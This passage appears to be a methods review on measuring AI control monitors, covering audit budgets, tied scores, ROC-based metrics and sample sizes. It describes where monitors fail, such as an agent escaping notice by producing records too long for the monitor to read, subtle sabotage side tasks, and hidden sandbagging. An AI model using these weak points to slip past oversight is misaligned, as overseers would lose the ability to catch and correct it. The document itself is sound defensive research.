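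*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the broader conclusion of Emmons and colleagues that a model's reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues examined correct answers that the model could not have reached without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the model almost never mentioned either influence. Apparently the patient's sex could affect the diagnosis without the model needing to reason about it. Bürger and colleagues think the science questions were probably a more favourable case, because the model had to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for. METR's replication is therefore better evidence about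 disguised reasoning of that kind than about subtle influences on a decision.

### Two meanings of "audit budget"

Many studies describe their target as an audit budget, an idea from AI control research, which studies how to use a capable model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The budget is often 1%, but researchers may define it as a share of benign episodes or of all episodes, and the two definitions can give very different catch rates.

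When the audit budget is defined as a share of benign episodes, it is the same as the false-positive rate. In the invented test, a budget of 1% allows 10 false alarms, which puts the threshold at 80, and the monitor catches 120 malicious episodes, or 60% of them. Those 120 do not count against the budget, so a reviewer who opened every flagged episode would open 130 of the 1,200, or nearly 11%.

If the budget is defined as a share of all episodes, 1% allows only 12 reviews. Even a perfect monitor, which would give its 12 highest scores to malicious episodes, would catch only 12 of the 200, or 6%. This limit also depends on how many malicious episodes the testers happened to make. With 400 instead of 200, the budget would allow 14 reviews, and the highest possible catch rate would fall to 3.5%. Under the other definition, the catch rate would still be about 60%, provided the extra attacks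 were of the same kind. This is why testers usually define the budget on benign episodes.

A simple equation links the two meanings:

flagged share = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The base rate is the share of all episodes that are malicious. In the test it is 200 / 1,200, or one in six. The flagged share is therefore 1/6 × 60% + 5/6 × 1% = 10.8%, which matches the 130 flagged episodes. The next table keeps the threshold at 80 and changes only the base rate.

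| Base rate (invented data, threshold 80) | Malicious and flagged | Benign and flagged | Flagged share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7%, as in the test | 10.0% | 0.83% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 0.99% | 1.59% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.999% | 1.06% |
| 0.01% | 0.006% | 0.9999% | 1.006% |

As malicious episodes become rarer, the flagged share approaches the false-positive rate of 1%. Rearranging the equation shows why. The difference between the two is

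base rate × (catch rate − false-positive rate),

which can never be more than the base rate itself. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about the original AI control work, which limited the total number of episodes sent for review, to 2% in its main setup. Where misuse is rare, almost all flagged traffic is benign, and the two limits coincide.

The false-positive rate approximates the share of episodes sent to reviewers only if malicious episodes are rare compared with the audit budget. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is malicious, and the monitor catches 30% of malicious episodes with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Malicious flags then make up 0.03% of all episodes and false alarms 0.01%, so reviewers get about 0.04% of episodes, four times the false-positive rate.

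The two budgets also behave differently when conditions change in a running system. A company with a fixed number of reviewers can have them open the highest-scoring 1% of each day's episodes without knowing which are benign, so their workload stays the same. But if many copies of an agent start misbehaving on the same day, some of the extra malicious episodes will fall outside that 1% and go unread. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags would jump, which might overwhelm the reviewers but would also show them that something had changed.

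Whichever definition testers use, they can compare the monitor with reviewing episodes at random. Reviewing a random 1% of episodes catches 1% of the malicious ones on average, so a monitor that catches 60% with a 1% false-positive rate catches 60 times as many as chance.

A single random draw can be a misleading baseline, though. *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (Chally and Jenish, 2026) tested monitors on agents that tried to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, some of which also had a hidden but harmless side task. Its baseline was one random ordering of the episodes. At a false-positive rate of 1.3%, a random ordering should catch about 1.3% of the episodes with a side task on average, but this one caught 7 of 150, or 4.7%. The monitor caught 9.3%, about 5 points more than this ordering and 8 points more than the expected result, which is the fairer comparison.

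### The size of the budget

Chally and Jenish say audit budgets in AI control are usually 1% to 5% of episodes. In principle, the budget should depend on how many episodes the reviewers can check. For the company with 100,000 episodes a day, a 1% budget means 1,000 daily reviews, which would keep about 21 people busy full time if each review took ten minutes. Two reviewers could check 96 episodes a day, a budget of about 0.1%. In the invented data, even a threshold of 90 gives 0.4% false alarms and catches only 45% of the malicious episodes, so at 0.1% the monitor would catch even fewer. A budget well above 1% might be practical if another AI reviews the episodes first, as in OpenAI's system, where automated investigation comes before the human response.

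In practice, researchers often choose a target for other reasons. METR chose 5% partly because lower rates would have needed many more benign runs. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because most of their monitors could reach it. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack they tested with the model Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. These are good reasons for an experiment, but they don't show that any company could tolerate false alarms on 5% or 10% of honest work. A budget of 1% is closer to what a large deployment might sustain, but without an estimate of traffic and review time, it is also a convention.

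The choice of false-positive rate can affect which agent looks more dangerous. In Debsarkar and Nahata's test, the monitor caught backdoors by older models more often than backdoors by Sonnet 5. The gap was 19 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%, 17 at 2% and 8 at 5%. At 5%, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so a reader who saw only that result might conclude that the newer model was no harder to catch. The right false-positive budget varies between companies, so testers can make their results useful to more of them by reporting catch rates at several budgets.

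### Tied scores and the saturation floor

Sometimes no threshold can meet the budget, because a threshold can't separate episodes with the same score. Suppose a second monitor in the invented test gives the top score of 100 to 50 of the 1,000 benign episodes. A threshold of 100 flags all 50, a false-positive rate of 5%, and a lower threshold flags at least as many. The only way to meet a 1% target is to flag nothing, however well the monitor ranks the remaining episodes. Pramod and colleagues call the lowest rate that such a monitor can reach when it flags anything, here 5%, its saturation floor.

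Ties are common because language models tend to use only a few of the numbers available to them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme example from outside monitoring. Language models marked Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. In a set of 15 scores used to compare graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 and 7.5, even though its written legal analyses were coherent.

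Chally and Jenish's original monitor could give any score from 0 to 1 but used only seven values across 225 episodes. It gave its highest score, 0.9, to 11 of the 75 benign episodes, so its lowest possible nonzero false-positive rate was 14.7%. When the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning, 19 benign episodes got the highest score, and that minimum rose to 25.3%. Neither version could reach any of the budgets they had planned to test, which ranged from 0.5% to 5%.

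Gaps can also occur further down the scale. In one of Pramod and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. A threshold of 10 flagged none of the benign episodes, and a threshold of 9 flagged about 14%. To stay within their 10% false-positive limit, Pramod and colleagues had to use a threshold of 10, which caught 55% of the harmful episodes. That is a catch rate at a false-positive rate near zero, so it would be unfair to compare it with another monitor's catch rate at 10%.

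Software that calculates a threshold from a percentile won't necessarily warn of this. It may return the tied score, and the monitor then flags every episode with that score. In early runs by Chally and Jenish, a nominal budget of 2% produced actual false-positive rates between 8% and 100%. In one comparison, the rate was 50% for the monitor that read only actions and 25% for the one that also read the reasoning, and this difference alone reversed the main result. They now choose the threshold by rank, so that it never flags more benign episodes than the budget allows, and print the actual false-positive rate beside every nominal budget.

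When scores tie, the false-positive rate also depends on whether the monitor flags scores at the threshold or only those above it. With a threshold of 100 in the invented example, the first rule flags 5% of benign episodes and the second flags none. Gao uses the second rule so that ties lead to too few false alarms instead of too many. The monitor then stays within the budget, but it may catch nothing.

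Failed responses are another source of ties. Pramod and colleagues found that Qwen3.6, with its default settings, spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and never gave a score. Their program recorded each missing score as the lowest possible one. With one prompt, the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, no better than chance. They recommend reporting the number of distinct scores as a check for this failure that takes no extra work. In METR's 2026 tests, some episodes were too long for the monitor to read, and METR gave these a suspicion score of 0. The worst case was GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 23% of runs affected. An agent could therefore appear to evade that monitor by producing a long record.

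### Ways to reach a smaller budget

One remedy is to get the monitor to use more of the scale. Chally and Jenish's original prompt told the monitor to give 0.9–1.0 for actions clearly unrelated to the task, 0.5–0.8 for suspicious ones and 0.0–0.2 for plausible ones. The monitor mostly repeated numbers from these bands. When Chally and Jenish described the levels in words and removed the numbers, the floor on the false-positive rate fell from 14.7% to 4.0%. When they also changed the scale to 0–100, it fell to 1.3%, or one of the 75 benign episodes, which is the lowest nonzero rate possible with a sample of that size.

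They then scored the same episodes with eight openly available models, including a fresh run of the original monitor.

| Monitor model | Saturation floor with numerical bands | Saturation floor without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (the original) | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 1.3% |
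| Mistral Small 24B | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98.7% | 1.3% |

With the bands in the prompt, gpt-oss 20B gave its top score to 74 of the 75 benign episodes. Without them, all eight monitors could reach a false-positive rate of 5.3% or lower, so the prompt's wording determined which audit budgets the testers could use.

Adding numbers to a scale does not help much if the monitor rarely uses most of them. Chally and Jenish cite Terekhov and colleagues, who found that monitors rarely gave scores not divisible by 5, and that a scale of 1–100 worked no better than 1–10. In Chally and Jenish's own data, removing the bands slightly improved the monitors' ranking of episodes, while widening the scale had no clear effect. Kim and colleagues found that the form of the scale changes the scores, so testers have to recalibrate the threshold after any change to its form.

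Lowering the floor also does not make a weak monitor strong. The 9.3% catch rate that Chally and Jenish compared with random review came from the improved 0–100 prompt. The test partly explains the low rate, because the agent never carried out the side task in 38 of the 150 episodes that had one. But most of the eight monitors ranked episodes only slightly better than chance, with or without the bands.

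Averaging several scores for each episode is another way to break ties. Pramod and colleagues ran most of their monitors five times on each message and took the mean. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the mean of five scores moves in steps of 0.2, which gives 46 possible values instead of 10. A message gets the top score only if all five runs give it a 10. Averaging takes up to five times as much computing, and it does not lower the scores of benign episodes that the monitor rates 10 every time. The Gemma monitors that had no usable threshold at 2% were already averaging five scores.

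For some of those monitors, the ties came from what they were asked to judge. In the tests where a malicious instruction arrived in a tool's output, the benign episodes also contained the instruction, but the agent ignored it. The monitor that scored the overall intent of the conversation gave the top score to 63% of these benign episodes, because its score reflected the presence of the instruction but not the agent's response to it. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action, using the same model and the same averaging, caught over 99% of the harmful episodes within the 10% limit, a far greater improvement than a finer scale could have produced.

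Testers can also use the probabilities a model assigns to possible scores instead of the single score it writes. Chally and Jenish averaged the possible first digits, weighted by their probabilities, which gives an almost continuous scale from a single run. On the seven models where this worked, it ranked episodes about as well as the prompt without bands. It failed completely on gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model whose output does not begin with a digit.

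If ties remain, the reviewers can choose among the tied episodes at random. In the invented example, 50 benign episodes share the top score and the budget allows 10, so the reviewers would open each top-scoring episode with probability 1/5. The false-positive rate then averages 1%, but the catch rate falls by the same factor of five. If 110 of the 200 malicious episodes also have the top score, the reviewers would open about 22 of them, a catch rate of 11%.

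This makes any budget reachable, but the monitor doesn't help choose among the tied episodes. It beats random review only if malicious episodes get the top score more often than benign ones. With Chally and Jenish's original prompt, 12.7% of the episodes with a side task got the top score, compared with 14.7% of the benign ones. To meet a 2% budget, reviewers would open 2 / 14.7, or about 14%, of the top-scoring episodes. They would then catch 14% of 12.7%, or about 1.7%, of the episodes with a side task. Reviewing 2% of all episodes at random would catch 2%.

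## Comparing monitors across thresholds: ROC curves and other metrics

A monitor's catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate describes its performance at a single threshold, and the monitor that catches the most at 1% may not catch the most at 5%. Researchers therefore often compare monitors by plotting the results for all thresholds or combining them into one number. Any such number gives some thresholds more weight than others, and the weighting can determine which monitor looks better.

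### The ROC curve and its area

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the catch rate, on the vertical axis, against the false-positive rate, on the horizontal axis, as the threshold falls. In the invented test, a threshold of 90 gives the point (0.4%, 45%), 80 gives (1%, 60%), 70 gives (3%, 75%), 60 gives (5%, 82%) and 50 gives (10%, 90%). Straight lines connect these points to each other and to the curve's two ends, which are (0%, 0%), where the threshold is too high to flag anything, and (100%, 100%), where the monitor flags every episode.

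A perfect monitor's curve rises up the left edge to 100% and then runs along the top. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* contrasts this with a useless model that gives every case the same score. That model can only flag everything or nothing, so its curve has just the two end points, joined by a diagonal line.

AUROC is the area under the curve. If *c*(*f*) is the catch rate at a false-positive rate of *f*, then, as in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023),

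AUROC = ∫₀¹ *c*(*f*) d*f*.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the average catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. It is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0.5 for one that guesses at random and 0.93 for the monitor in the invented test.

The area also equals the chance, introduced with METR's results, that a random malicious episode outscores a random benign one. Gao counts ties as half and writes this as

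AUROC = Pr(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ Pr(*s*₊ = *s*₋),

where *s*₊ is the score of the malicious episode and *s*₋ that of the benign one. Suppose two malicious episodes score 90 and 60, and three benign ones score 70, 60 and 20. There are six pairs. The 90 beats all three benign scores, while the 60 loses to the 70, ties with the 60 and beats the 20. That makes 4½ out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. The invented test has 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 pairs, and the malicious episode wins about 186,000 of them.

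The two definitions agree because both average the same catch rates. When the threshold is set at one benign episode's score, the catch rate is, ignoring ties, the chance that a random malicious episode scores higher. Averaging this over all 1,000 benign episodes gives the chance that a random malicious episode outscores a random benign one. It also gives the area under the curve, because each benign episode accounts for one-thousandth of the horizontal axis.

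AUROC has advantages besides not depending on a threshold. Its expected value stays the same if testers add more malicious episodes of the same kind. Since only the order of the scores matters, testers can also compare a monitor that scores from 0 to 1 with one that scores from 0 to 100.

### Two monitors with the same AUROC

A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be nearly useless at any threshold a company could afford. Take two more invented monitors:

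- Monitor A gives 60% of malicious episodes higher scores than any benign episode, and scores the rest no better than chance. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1).
- Monitor B scores every malicious episode about as high as the most suspicious 40% of benign ones, but can't tell them apart within that group. Its curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and is flat from there.

Monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80. For A, the area is (0.6 + 1) / 2, and for B it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, Monitor A catches 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 60.4% of malicious episodes, and Monitor B catches 0.01 / 0.4 = 2.5%.

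Monitor B overtakes A at a false-positive rate of about 29%, and at 40% it catches every malicious episode while A catches 76%. B might therefore work as a cheap filter in front of a stronger monitor. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) tested two-stage systems of this kind for detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The best cheap filters cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing overall performance. If a person reviews every flag, though, B is hardly better than reviewing episodes at random.

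AUROC hides the difference because 99% of the horizontal axis lies above a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented test, about 92% of the area under the curve comes from false-positive rates above 10%, where nobody would set a threshold if people had to review the flags.

Gao reports similar gaps for real activation monitors. One monitor, which detected high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate. The actual rate was 0.7%, so the monitor would probably catch more than 64% at a true 5%.

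In a more extreme example, a monitor predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922 on individual runs. Gao then grouped the runs into cases of up to ten attempts each and set thresholds for 5% and 10% budgets. Of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, the monitor caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so part of the problem was again that the thresholds were too strict. Still, a reader who knew only the AUROC would have expected the monitor to be useful.

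Gao also found that a monitor's AUROC can fall while its catch rate at a given false-positive budget rises. A monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.934. When Gao trained it to do well at false-positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell to 0.918, but its catch rate at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have meant picking the worse monitor for that budget. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at 5% lowered the catch rate from 72% to 57%.

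### Measures for low false-positive rates

The simplest remedy is to report the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. This is easy to interpret and directly relevant to a company with that false-positive budget. But in the invented test, only ten benign episodes determine the threshold, so a few unusual ones could change the result a lot. Cunningham and colleagues consider this metric too noisy for comparing their classifiers.

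Partial AUROC averages over a range instead. It is the area under the curve up to some maximum false-positive rate *p*, usually divided by *p* so that a perfect monitor scores 1:

partial AUROC = (1 / *p*) ∫₀ᵖ *c*(*f*) d*f*.

With *p* = 10%, the area in the invented test is 0.076. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.76, so the average catch rate is 76% over false-positive rates from 0% to 10%. Papers rescale the area differently, so readers need to know the convention as well as the range. Under another convention, which scores random guessing at 0.5 and a perfect monitor at 1, the same curve would score 0.88.

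Partial AUROC also has a ranking interpretation. *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (2020) describes a competition to detect faulty machines from their sounds. Its formula for partial AUROC compares each faulty recording with only the 10% of normal recordings that scored highest. In the invented test, this means comparing each malicious episode with the 100 highest-scoring benign ones. The organisers chose this measure because people stop trusting a system that often gives false alerts.

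Log-AUROC goes further towards the low end by plotting the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale. For a range from *a* to *b*,

log-AUROC = ∫ *c*(*f*) d(log₁₀ *f*) / (log₁₀ *b* − log₁₀ *a*),

with the integral taken from *a* to *b*. Cunningham and colleagues use a range from 0.1% to 10%, which makes the denominator 2. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) adopts the same range for the same reasons. The measure is older than AI monitoring. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025), which is about searching for drug molecules, credits it to Mysinger and Shoichet (2010). It also calculates that guessing scores about 0.0215 over this range, so a log-AUROC of 0.3 is much better than chance, whereas an AUROC of 0.3 would be worse.

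The measures differ in how much weight they give to each range of false-positive rates:

| Measure | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| Partial AUROC, up to 10% | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Log-AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each weighting implies an assumption about where companies will set their thresholds. AUROC treats every false-positive rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Partial AUROC does the same up to its limit of 10%, so half its weight falls between 5% and 10%. Log-AUROC treats each tenfold range as equally likely, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

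These assumptions can reverse a ranking. The next table compares the monitor from the invented test with Monitors A and B.

| Invented data | Original monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Catch rate at 5% false positives | 82% | 62% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Catch rate at 1% false positives | 60% | 60.4% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Partial AUROC up to 10%, rescaled | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
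| Log-AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The original monitor scores clearly higher than Monitor A on AUROC and partial AUROC. A scores higher on log-AUROC because it still catches 60% of malicious episodes when almost no false alarms are allowed. A company should choose the original monitor if it can review 5% of honest episodes, but A if it can review only 0.1%.

Log-AUROC also depends on the lower limit researchers choose for the range, which can't be zero because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. Moving the limit from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the original monitor's score from 0.55 to 0.38 but leave Monitor A's at 0.61.

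Small samples make this worse. In the invented test, 30% of the weight in log-AUROC falls between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, a range that depends on only the four benign episodes scoring 90 or more. The 0.55 figure assumes a straight line from the origin to the point for threshold 90. The result could range from 0.48 to 0.61, depending on how those four episodes rank among the highest-scoring malicious ones. Averaging over a range reduces noise only if there are enough benign episodes at its lower end.

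### A precedent in privacy research

Privacy researchers had a similar debate about membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to judging these attacks by average accuracy or AUROC. They compared an attack that is always right about 0.1% of people and no better than chance for everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to privacy.

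Carlini and colleagues also tested an existing attack that was 60% accurate on an even mix of members and non-members. It did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no members. They recommend plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, and optionally reporting the catch rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. More recent work on these attacks has followed this recommendation. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports partial AUROC alongside the catch rate, as a more stable summary of performance at low false-positive rates, and treats ordinary AUROC as supplementary.

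The argument only partly applies to monitors. A privacy attack succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few people, but a monitor that reliably catches only 0.1% of malicious agents has failed. The reason to focus on low false-positive rates for monitors is that reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. Plotting the whole curve on a logarithmic scale is still good advice, because readers can look up the catch rate at their own budget without accepting anyone else's weighting.

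### Accuracy, F1 and precision-recall curves

Some common measures depend on how many malicious episodes the testers included. One is accuracy, the share of episodes that the monitor classified correctly. At a threshold of 80 in the invented test, accuracy is (120 + 990) / 1,200, or 92.5%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would still score 83%.

F1 combines precision and the catch rate in their harmonic mean:

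F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

At the same threshold, precision is 92% and the catch rate is 60%, so F1 is 0.73. F1 doesn't count the benign episodes a monitor correctly passes, so a monitor that flags everything can have a high F1. On a test with 5,000 malicious episodes and 1,000 benign ones, its F1 would be 0.91.

The next table keeps the monitor and the 1,000 benign episodes the same and changes only the number of malicious episodes.

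| Malicious episodes (invented data) | Accuracy, threshold 80 | Precision, threshold 80 | F1, threshold 80 | F1, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.5% | 98% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 92.5% | 92% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.26 |

With 1,000 malicious episodes, F1 is higher at a threshold of 50 than at 80. With 20, it is more than twice as high at 80 as at 50. If testers use F1 to choose a threshold, their choice therefore depends partly on the mix of episodes in their test. Accuracy rises as malicious episodes become rarer, but with 20 of them, a monitor that never flags anything scores 98.0%.

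A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the catch rate (or recall), also depends on the base rate. In the table, the point for threshold 80 keeps its catch rate of 60%, but its precision drops from 98% to 55% as the base rate falls. On an ROC curve, the point would stay at a false-positive rate of 1% and a catch rate of 60%.

Carlini and colleagues prefer ROC curves because the true share of members in a population is often unknown. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that catch rates at low false-positive rates don't account for how rare members usually are. Both points are valid. Reviewers need to know how many of their flags will be real, but a precision-recall curve shows this only if the test has the same mix of episodes as their own traffic, which it rarely does.

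### OpenAI's g-mean²

Guan and colleagues wanted to compare how easy different models are to monitor, and to track one model over the course of its training. Models misbehave at different rates, and a single model's rate can change during training. With F1 or accuracy, a model could seem to become harder to monitor merely because it misbehaved less often. They therefore chose a measure that does not depend on the base rate:

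g-mean² = catch rate × true-negative rate.

G-mean² is named after the geometric mean of the catch rate and the true-negative rate, which is the square root of their product. Guan and colleagues use the square to penalise failures more heavily. Squaring also makes the result easier to interpret, because when the true-negative rate is close to 1, g-mean² is close to the catch rate. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

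One example is a monitor whose catch rate and true-negative rate are both 99%. Its g-mean² is 0.98 regardless of what share of episodes is malicious. Its F1 is 0.99 if half the episodes are malicious, but only 0.66 if one in a hundred is.

Being independent of the base rate does not make g-mean² a good guide for choosing a threshold. In the invented test, it is 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.59 at a threshold of 80 and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 at a threshold of 50. The lower threshold gets a much better score despite producing ten times as many false alarms, because the catch rate rises by half while the true-negative rate falls by only about a tenth, from 99% to 90%.

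Monitors A and B show the problem more clearly. At its best threshold for g-mean², Monitor A catches 60% of malicious episodes with no false alarms and scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. Monitor B catches all malicious episodes but flags 40% of benign ones, and also scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.60.

Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors to a fixed false-positive rate, although they acknowledge that doing so is common in AI control research. In the tests where an agent's misbehaviour was evident from the outcome, they attribute most of the low scores to low true-negative rates, not missed misbehaviour. Some of the apparent false alarms were labelling problems, because the monitor had flagged agents that tried and failed to complete a side task. They expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. A low g-mean² can therefore mean that agents evade the monitor or that the monitor flags too much, and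 readers need to see the true-positive and true-negative rates separately to know which.

The formula also varies with the type of test. Some tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of these routes in the model's reasoning. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used none of them, so these tests have no reliable negatives. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true-negative rate to 1, which makes g-mean² equal to the catch rate.

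Other tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor detects its influence on the answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least (85 − 25) / 85, or 71%, of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues give the monitor a full score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of the hinted answers, and a proportionally lower score below that. They multiply this score by the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one measured with the hint and one without.

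This version was sensitive to noise. If a hint has no effect, random variation will still make it look effective on about half the questions, and the original method kept all of those. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by dividing the answers to each question into two groups, using one to check that the hint has a clear effect and the other to calculate the score. The correction removed an apparent decline, late in one model's training, in how well the monitor detected sandbagging. By that stage, too few questions showed a real effect for the score to be meaningful. OpenAI has since added results from these tests to the system cards of several models and says it will report them for future ones, so g-mean² is likely to appear more often.

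*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* also uses g-mean² instead of F1, but adds AUROC because g-mean² depends on how the threshold is tuned. On six of its nine tasks, probes and simple word-frequency classifiers trained on task-specific data outperformed language-model monitors. A symmetric score makes sense for those tasks because false positives and false negatives matter equally, but the two errors seldom matter equally for a monitor of deployed agents, where honest episodes vastly outnumber malicious ones.

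### Comparing monitors on the same episodes

A comparison of monitors is easiest to interpret when all the monitors read the same episodes and have the same false-positive budget. The study by Arnav and colleagues and a follow-up by the research group Aether come close to this. Arnav and colleagues gave agents single-step Python problems with harmful side tasks, and kept only the attempts that completed both the problem and the side task. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the most capable agents.

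Reading the agent's reasoning helped on some side tasks and hurt on others, so Arnav and colleagues also built a hybrid monitor that scores the reasoning and the actions separately and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, for example, reasoning that scores 20 and code that scores 90 would give 55, so harmless-looking reasoning can't fully offset suspicious code. The hybrid beat both simpler monitors for every agent and task tested. On subtle side tasks, it caught twice as many attempts as a monitor that read only the actions.

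That factor of two partly reflects how Arnav and colleagues defined "subtle". They called a side task subtle if the action-only monitor caught less than half of the attempts at it, so that monitor's catch rate on subtle tasks was low by definition. The hybrid also performed poorly in absolute terms in some cases. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught fewer than 8% of the subtle attempts by one agent, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, under four of the six sets of instructions for avoiding detection.

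Aether noticed that the monitor often quoted an incriminating passage from the agent's reasoning but then gave a very low suspicion score. It therefore split the job between two models, a method it calls extract-and-evaluate. One model picks out suspicious quotes, and the other gives a score based only on the coding problem and those quotes. Aether tested this on the same episodes that Arnav and colleagues used, and set the threshold using runs in which the agent had no side task.

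The first published results were wrong because of a bug in Aether's code. The table gives the gain in catch rate, in percentage points, over the best of Arnav and colleagues' monitors at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Side tasks | GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, as first published | GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, corrected | GPT-4.1 as the scoring model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.7 | 12.0 | 27.3 |
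| Subtle | 31.0 | 18.2 | 38.1 |
| Not subtle | 9.2 | −0.3 | 5.7 |

The correction halved the headline gain and eliminated the gain on side tasks that were not subtle. It also showed that a stronger scoring model helped much more than Aether had first thought. Before the correction, telling the scoring model to look for deviations from the problem had seemed to work best, but afterwards telling it to look for suspicious behaviour did better.

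The corrected gain of 12 points is substantial, but some of it may not come from splitting the job. Aether also told the scoring model what scores of 0, 50 and 100 mean and asked it to use the whole range, not just round numbers, which may have helped by breaking ties. Aether tried two other changes to the original monitor, a revised prompt and asking for quotes before the score, and neither helped nearly as much. But separating the two effects would require testing the original monitor with the new scale.

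The method also can't recover evidence that the first model leaves out. One side task was to make the code at least twice as long as the reference solution, and the first model often left out the passages that mentioned this goal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the quotes instead, with GPT-4.1 mini still doing the scoring, the gain on subtle side tasks rose from 18.2 to 27.8 points.

Aether warns that picking the right quotes may be harder in long episodes, where much more of the agent's behaviour is unrelated to the side task. Pramod and colleagues' tests on multi-step misuse give this some support. Their monitor that picked out quotes had the same false-positive rate as one that read the whole record, but flagged slightly fewer harmful episodes.

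## How many episodes are needed, and how uncertain the rates are

In the invented test, the false-positive rate of 1% at a threshold of 80 comes from only ten false alarms in 1,000 benign episodes. Another 1,000 episodes of the same kind could easily produce six false alarms, or fifteen. Testers need more benign episodes to measure a lower false-positive rate, and any error in that rate carries over into the catch rate.

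### Intervals for a low false-positive rate

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Suppose a monitor flags one of 100 benign episodes. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing one or fewer false alarms, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing any.

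| Benign episodes | False alarms | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |

With 100 benign episodes, testers can't tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 5% or 0.1%. The relative precision of a measured rate depends mainly on the number of false alarms. With ten false alarms, the estimated range for the true rate runs from about half to nearly twice the observed rate, whether they come from 1,000 episodes or 10,000. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision as a rate of 1% therefore takes ten times as many benign episodes.

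### When there are no false alarms

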